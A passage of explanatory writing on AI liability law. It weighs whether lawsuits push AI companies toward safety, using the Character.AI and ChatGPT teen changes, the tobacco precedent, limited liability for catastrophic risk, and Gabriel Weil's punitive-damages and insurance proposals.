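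There is some evidence that lawsuits lead AI companies to change their products. Character.AI stopped under-18s from holding open-ended conversations with its chatbots in November 2025, a year after Megan Garcia sued the company. OpenAI introduced its version of ChatGPT for teenagers while it faced dozens of lawsuits. Bad publicity and the prospect of new laws may have mattered as much. Tobacco is a less encouraging example, since cigarette makers faced lawsuits for forty years and kept selling much the same product. They expected to win, and when they finally lost, they passed the cost on to their customers.

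The incentive is even weaker for very large disasters, because a company can't lose more than it owns. In an invented example, a company worth $1 trillion is developing a model with a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing $20 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $20 billion, but the company's expected loss is only $1 billion. A $5 billion precaution that removed the danger would be well worth it for the public, but the company would expect to lose money on it.

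The law professor Gabriel Weil has proposed narrowing this gap by having courts award punitive damages after smaller accidents that could have been much worse, so that companies pay for the risk they took as well as the harm that resulted. He would also require developers to carry insurance. California's suit over the attack on Hugging Face resembles the first idea, because it treats a contained incident as a sign of a larger danger. But American courts generally keep punitive damages in proportion to the actual injury, so they would probably have to change their rules to make such awards large enough.

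Liability also does not deter managers who think a catastrophe is impossible, because they will not spend money to avoid being sued for one. A law requiring safety tests before release would apply to them too, which is a strong reason to want such a law even if the lawsuits continue.
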